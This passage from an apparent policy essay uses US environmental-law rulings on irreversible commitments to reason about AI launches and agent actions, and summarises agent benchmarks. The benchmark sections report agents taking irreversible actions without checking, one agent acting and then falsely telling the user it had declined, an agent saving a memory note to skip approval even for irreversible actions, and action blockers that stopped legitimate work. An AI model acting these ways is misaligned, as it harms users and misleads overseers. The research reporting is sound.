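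None of these tools is much use outside the owner's systems. Even if OpenAI had saved a copy of every file in its own test environment, it could not have restored a file on Hugging Face's servers. Even a very good undo function leaves many actions to fix when an agent has taken thousands. If it reversed 99% of 17,000 actions, people would have to deal with the other 170, which would probably include the worst ones, because actions that are easy to undo tend to do less damage. For agents that can reach other people's computers, limiting in advance what they can do is therefore more useful than trying to undo their actions afterwards.

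Customers can also prepare for a withdrawal. Few companies knew before 12 June which of their tools would stop without Fable 5, and the shutdown was an unplanned version of the rehearsal that Qien Huang recommends. A provider could run a planned one by switching a model off for an hour on a date announced in advance. Customers would learn whether their software moves smoothly to another model and what to fix if it doesn't. An hour would reveal broken software but not lost skills, so a hospital would need a longer rehearsal to test whether its staff could work without the model.

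## How reliably reversibility can be judged in advance

The reversibility rule works only if someone can tell beforehand whether a decision can be undone. American officials and judges have had to judge this for decades in decisions about forests and wildlife. Researchers have recently tested whether AI agents can judge it for their own actions.

### How American courts draw the line

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to write a detailed study, called an environmental impact statement, before any major action that significantly affects the environment. Projects pass through many stages, so courts had to decide when the study is due. In *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required it before an agency makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment" of resources.

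The Endangered Species Act uses nearly the same words in a prohibition. Once an agency has begun consulting wildlife officials about a project, it may not make a commitment that would rule out less harmful alternatives.

Courts also issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something, to protect people from irreparable harm. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs or if the available remedies aren't enough. Sunstein adds that a loss may also be irreparable if outsiders can never know whether a remedy is enough. For example, a judge could establish what a fraud victim lost, but not how much money would make up for pornographic pictures that strangers had made using someone's face.

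The Ninth Circuit's *Conner v. Burford* (1988) concerned oil and gas leases in two Montana national forests. In 1981 the US Forest Service recommended leasing 1.3 million acres, and the Bureau of Land Management then sold more than 700 leases. The Forest Service wrote no impact statement because it thought selling a lease would not by itself significantly affect the land. James Conner, a local man, and two Montana groups sued.

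Some leases barred any use of the land's surface unless the Bureau later gave specific approval. Under the ordinary leases, officials could impose reasonable conditions on drilling and road-building but could not forbid them.

In 1985 the district judge ruled that both ordinary leases and those with the strict condition needed an impact statement, fearing "a piecemeal invasion of the forests". According to ELR's *Conner v. Burford* (1985), a summary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, one reason was that officials could change or remove the strict condition without writing a statement. Three years later the appeals court disagreed about the strict leases, reasoning that selling one did not commit the government to anything as long as it kept an absolute right to refuse. An ordinary lease was an irreversible commitment even before any digging began, because the government had given up that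 right.

The appeals court's test depends on who can still refuse, which someone can look up in a contract without forecasting what drilling would do to grizzly bears. Even so, the leases were hard to sort. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court, states that 57 leases were strict throughout, about 500 were strict for only part of their land, and the government didn't yet know how much land the ruling covered. In the Bob Marshall case, six years after the government began issuing the 19 disputed leases, which covered 42,000 acres, the Ninth Circuit couldn't tell from the record which were strict and left the district court to work it out.

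Courts in other cases reached different answers. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that the first environmental challenge to an oil lease on federal land came more than a decade after the 1969 law took effect. According to ELR's *Sierra Club v. Peterson*, the court in that case held that leasing without strict conditions was an irreversible commitment, and that stricter terms would postpone that commitment. ELR's *False Pass, Village of v. Clark* reports that a sale of offshore leases was not an irreversible commitment, because the law on offshore drilling requires further reviews at later stages.

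The courts also disagreed about what an agency should do when it doesn't know what companies will build. In 1987, another appeals court excused an agency from writing an environmental impact statement because the plans were too vague when it sold the lease. In Conner, the judges said an agency facing the same uncertainty could sell strict leases instead.

Published weights resemble an ordinary lease, because the developer can no longer refuse anything. A hosted model falls between an ordinary lease and a strict one. Its provider can stop any customer, but customers start using the model without asking, so harm can occur before the provider stops them. A model that the developer offers to one approved customer at a time, as OpenAI did during the GPT-5.6 preview, is closest to a strict lease.

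The majority required wildlife officials to assess the effects on endangered species of everything from the lease sale to the closing of the wells, using the best information they had. It did not accept the officials' excuse that they knew too little about the later stages. Every lease let the government block activity likely to threaten a protected species, but the majority did not think this was enough. Judge Wallace, dissenting, thought it made leasing a separate stage that officials could assess by itself.

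In April 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the common rules for environmental review that all federal agencies had followed, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures. In May the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway for Utah's oil fields, that judges should defer to agencies on the scope of a review, and that an agency need not study separate projects, such as the wells that would use the railway. The statute still requires agencies to describe irreversible commitments, but the officials who want a project now have more say over when the commitment takes place.

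### Whether AI agents recognise irreversible actions

An AI agent often has to make this judgement alone, because nobody checks each of its actions first. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs in one detail, such as a missing fact or a contradictory record, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores a point only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Random guessing earns at most 25%.

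The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step like this limits which corrections are possible later. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had declined.

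More capable models weren't reliably more careful. Newer Claude and Gemini models correctly held back more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

The newest models that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models alongside 36 earlier ones. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, and two reservations match the name. When the search listed both, only 6 of the 36 earlier models cancelled a reservation in more than half of their runs. When the search showed one reservation but reported that two matched, 23 did. The three newest models looked up the second reservation every time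 and never cancelled.

When the search showed one reservation and gave no sign of another, the newest models cancelled it in 93–100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that greater intelligence would not help, because if everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one reservation or two, it is equally likely to act without asking first in both cases. A note saying that other reservations might match reduced the newest models' cancellation rate to 3–14% but barely affected earlier models.

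Knowing that an action can be undone may also make agents less careful. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for restoring whatever they had cancelled, and the agents that had been cautious then acted more often. That would be reasonable if they told the user about their doubts in time for the user to object, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in time in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A company does much the same when it launches a reversible product without telling customers what might be wrong with it.

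An agent can also apply a judgement about a small matter to large ones. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete a file created that morning and confirmed the request when the agent checked. The agent then saved a note for future sessions saying that the user wanted no requests for approval, "even for irreversible actions".

### Why people and software misjudge

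Nobody seems to have tested human experts in the same way, by asking them which harms of an AI system would be permanent and checking their answers years later. The closest evidence is individual misjudgements, such as OpenAI's short-lived removal of GPT-4o in August 2025.

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, explains why experts would probably be worst at judging the most serious harms. Rare disasters hardly ever appear in the data, so nobody can estimate their likelihood from it. Feedback between the parts of a system also makes extreme outcomes more common than they would be under a bell curve.

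People disagree about much smaller actions too. *Can You Undo It?* applies its five classes to 536 tools that agents use, such as functions for editing a file or issuing a refund. Its draft labels mark 115 as irreversible and 333 as changing nothing. A co-author then reviewed 148 labels with an AI's help, agreeing with 75, rating 67 as harder to undo, and rating only 6 as easier. The review wasn't independent, since the co-author mostly approved ratings the AI had proposed. But the disagreements came from real questions, such as whether an outsider might already have seen a change and whether somebody else would have to repair it.

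The same action can also be reversible in one setting and permanent in another. In tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text typed into a web page in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text typed into a rich-text editor. *Revisable by Design* (2026) claims that the share of a task's actions that can be undone is fixed by its tools and known before the task begins. The browser results suggest that a list of tools isn't enough to determine that share.

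An action can also become irreversible without anyone noticing. If an agent creates a database table by mistake, deleting it is easy. But once a colleague has added a row, deleting the table destroys the colleague's work, and a check that compares the database with its original state would still pass. The Collingridge dilemma describes the same process in whole industries, where a technology becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it.

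Other effects happen where the person judging can't see them. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) gives examples of actions that take a few keystrokes but spread through institutions, such as a judge publishing a sentence or a moderator removing a post during a political crisis. The moderator can restore the post the next day, but by then the crisis may have changed. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) found that after someone deletes a record from an agent's memory, the agent can sometimes reconstruct the information from other things it stored. A company's engineers might therefore believe they have deleted a patient's details, as promised, when the agent can still reveal them.

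A mistake that an official would call reversible when examining it alone can become permanent at scale. If a company's staff can correct 50 of an agent's mistakes a day and the agent makes 40, they can undo all of them. If the company doubles its use of the agent, it will make 80 mistakes a day, and 900 will be uncorrected after a month. By the time the staff reach the oldest ones, some customers will have missed a flight or a deadline.

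The people who classify a decision may also want a particular answer. The Forest Service recommended the Montana leases and also decided they were too insignificant to study. It may have done so in good faith, since an office that believes in a project will tend to think it harmless.

Makers of software tools don't show a clear bias of this kind. Many attach hints to their tools that say, for example, whether a tool only reads data. *Can You Undo It?* compared these hints with its own labels for 481 tools. In 20 cases the hints would have let an agent proceed where the label required approval, and in 41 the hints were stricter. But the makers of a simple file tool gain little from calling it reversible, whereas a company about to launch a model could save months by calling the launch reversible.

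### What a wrong label costs

In the earlier example, a model has a 20% chance of being harmful, and officials can find out whether it is by waiting, which lowers the payoff by 5. Suppose they can't tell whether the harm would be irreversible, with a loss of 100, or reversible, with a loss of 10. If they wrongly call it reversible and release the model at once, the average payoff is 4 instead of 19, a difference of 15. If they wrongly call it irreversible and wait, the average payoff is 19 instead of 22, a difference of 3.

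If s is the chance that the harm is irreversible, waiting is better when 15s > 3(1 − s), which means s is greater than one in six. Officials should therefore delay some decisions they think are probably reversible. But the threshold depends heavily on the other numbers.

| What changes in the example | Cost of wrongly releasing | Cost of wrongly waiting | Wait if the chance of irreversibility is above |
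|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 3 | 17% |
| The test finds only half of harmful models | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| The test finds only one harmful model in five | None | 5 | Never wait |
| The irreversible loss is 1,000 | 195 | 3 | 1.5% |
| The delay costs 1 instead of 5 | 19 | None | Always wait |

In the third row, the test is too weak to justify the delay even for an irreversible loss of 100, so the label makes no difference. In the last row, the delay sacrifices so little that it is justified even for a reversible harm. The label matters most between these extremes, when the test is good and the delay sacrifices a fair amount.

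Officials may be unable to assign a number to s. Farber suggests that they then pick the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, and decide how much weight, α, to give the worst. Releasing the model now is worth 22 in the best case and 4 in the worst, for a weighted value of 22 − 18α. Waiting is worth 19 in both cases, so it is better when α is greater than one-sixth. The threshold is the same as before, but α measures how pessimistic the officials are rather than what they know. An official who gave the two cases equal weight would wait.

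How many launches a one-in-six threshold delays depends partly on how accurate the labels are. In 100 launches like the one in the example, 10 are irreversible. If the labels catch 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90, the rule delays 27 launches. It gains 9 × 15 = 135 from the correct delays and loses 18 × 3 = 54 from the wrong ones, for a net gain of 81, even though it delays almost three times as many launches as intended. If the labels wrongly flag 45 launches, the rule delays 54 and does no better than having no rule, because the gains and losses cancel out. Delaying all 100 would gain 150 and lose 270, which is worse than having no rule.

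Each of these 100 launches has a one-in-five chance of harm, far higher than for an ordinary software update. If the chance were 1%, a perfect test would prevent an average loss of only 1 even when the harm is irreversible, and the delay would still cause a loss of 5. So if someone first sets aside launches that are unlikely to do serious harm, the rule can slow only a few decisions even when reversibility is uncertain. The rule then depends, again, on a judgement about what a model can do.

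For agents' actions, the rule slows much more than its supporters intend. *Can You Undo It?* replayed the records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, with no attacker, to see how often its gate would have paused to ask a person. The gate would have paused 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have gone through without a pause. Fewer than a third of the tools have labels that call for approval, but most jobs people give an agent involve changing something at some point.

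Waiting for a click takes far less time than a month's delay, so interrupting most tasks may still be worthwhile. But a person who has to approve one or two actions in every task may stop reading the requests, and then the approval step slows the work without preventing anything.

### Ways to reduce the errors

One response is to treat anything unclassified as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* does this for unlabelled tools, which is sensible for a single unfamiliar action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version. Its software searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse an action and scores the sequence by its weakest step. If it finds no sequence, or the score is below 0.8, it blocks the action.

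Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents did their jobs better with the blocker in eight of the eighteen combinations. Four of the weaker models improved at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the stronger models usually did worse. At the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 because many legitimate requests cannot be cleanly reversed. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the blocker prevented. The blocker also relies on handwritten labels, so any errors in them carry over to its decisions.

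The courts' version of a cautious default gives up less. In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* and *Conner*, agencies that didn't know enough to study the effects could still sell leases if they kept the right to refuse. A company unsure whether a launch is reversible could likewise choose a version that is easier to withdraw, such as a preview for known customers, instead of stopping. Many of the benefits would continue during the test. If that reduced the loss due to caution from 5 to 1, waiting would be worthwhile whatever the chance of irreversibility, so the company wouldn't need to settle whether the launch was reversible.

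Having someone independent classify decisions deals with the problem of self-interest. Judges with no stake in the oil overruled the Forest Service, but it took six years, and unclear leases made their work harder. An outside reviewer of AI launches would need a better record. Before a launch, the developer could write down who can still stop the system, how they would do it, how long that would take, and which uses would have begun by then. The reviewer could check most of this and test some of it in a rehearsal like Huang's.

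The Bob Marshall ruling adds a duty that applies whether or not a decision is classed as irreversible. The judges held that strict leases needed no impact statement because they committed nothing irreversibly. But agencies still had to consider alternatives, including issuing no leases at all, because leasing made harmful activity possible later. A government could similarly ask a company to compare a large hosted launch with a smaller one, or with none, and publish its reasons. Doing this would take days rather than months. If the company had misclassified the launch, somebody would at least have considered the alternatives while they were still available.

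Part of the remedy for agents is to give them the information they need. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also required the customer's street to match, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had when there was only one such customer. Telling agents to act only on what the user's words authorised also cut wrong cancellations from 54% to 9% when the search reported a second match. But most agents then held back much more often even when there was only one reservation and no reason to hesitate.

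Labels need to change as evidence arrives, and it should be harder to relax them than to tighten them. The Montana district judge worried that officials could drop the strict condition without a new study, which would have made a reversible decision irreversible through a change in paperwork. The rules in *Can You Undo It?* guard against this by requiring an organisation to record why it gives an action a milder label. They forbid a milder label for any action that reveals information to outsiders. If a mild label depends on saving a copy of a file first and the copy fails, the stricter label applies again.

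Evidence that a decision needs a stricter label can come too late, for example after a company has published a model's weights. The freeze in the Endangered Species Act helps to avoid this by letting an agency continue only work that keeps the alternatives open while experts decide. A similar rule would have let Moonshot keep selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October while reviewers tested the model, but not publish the weights until they had finished.
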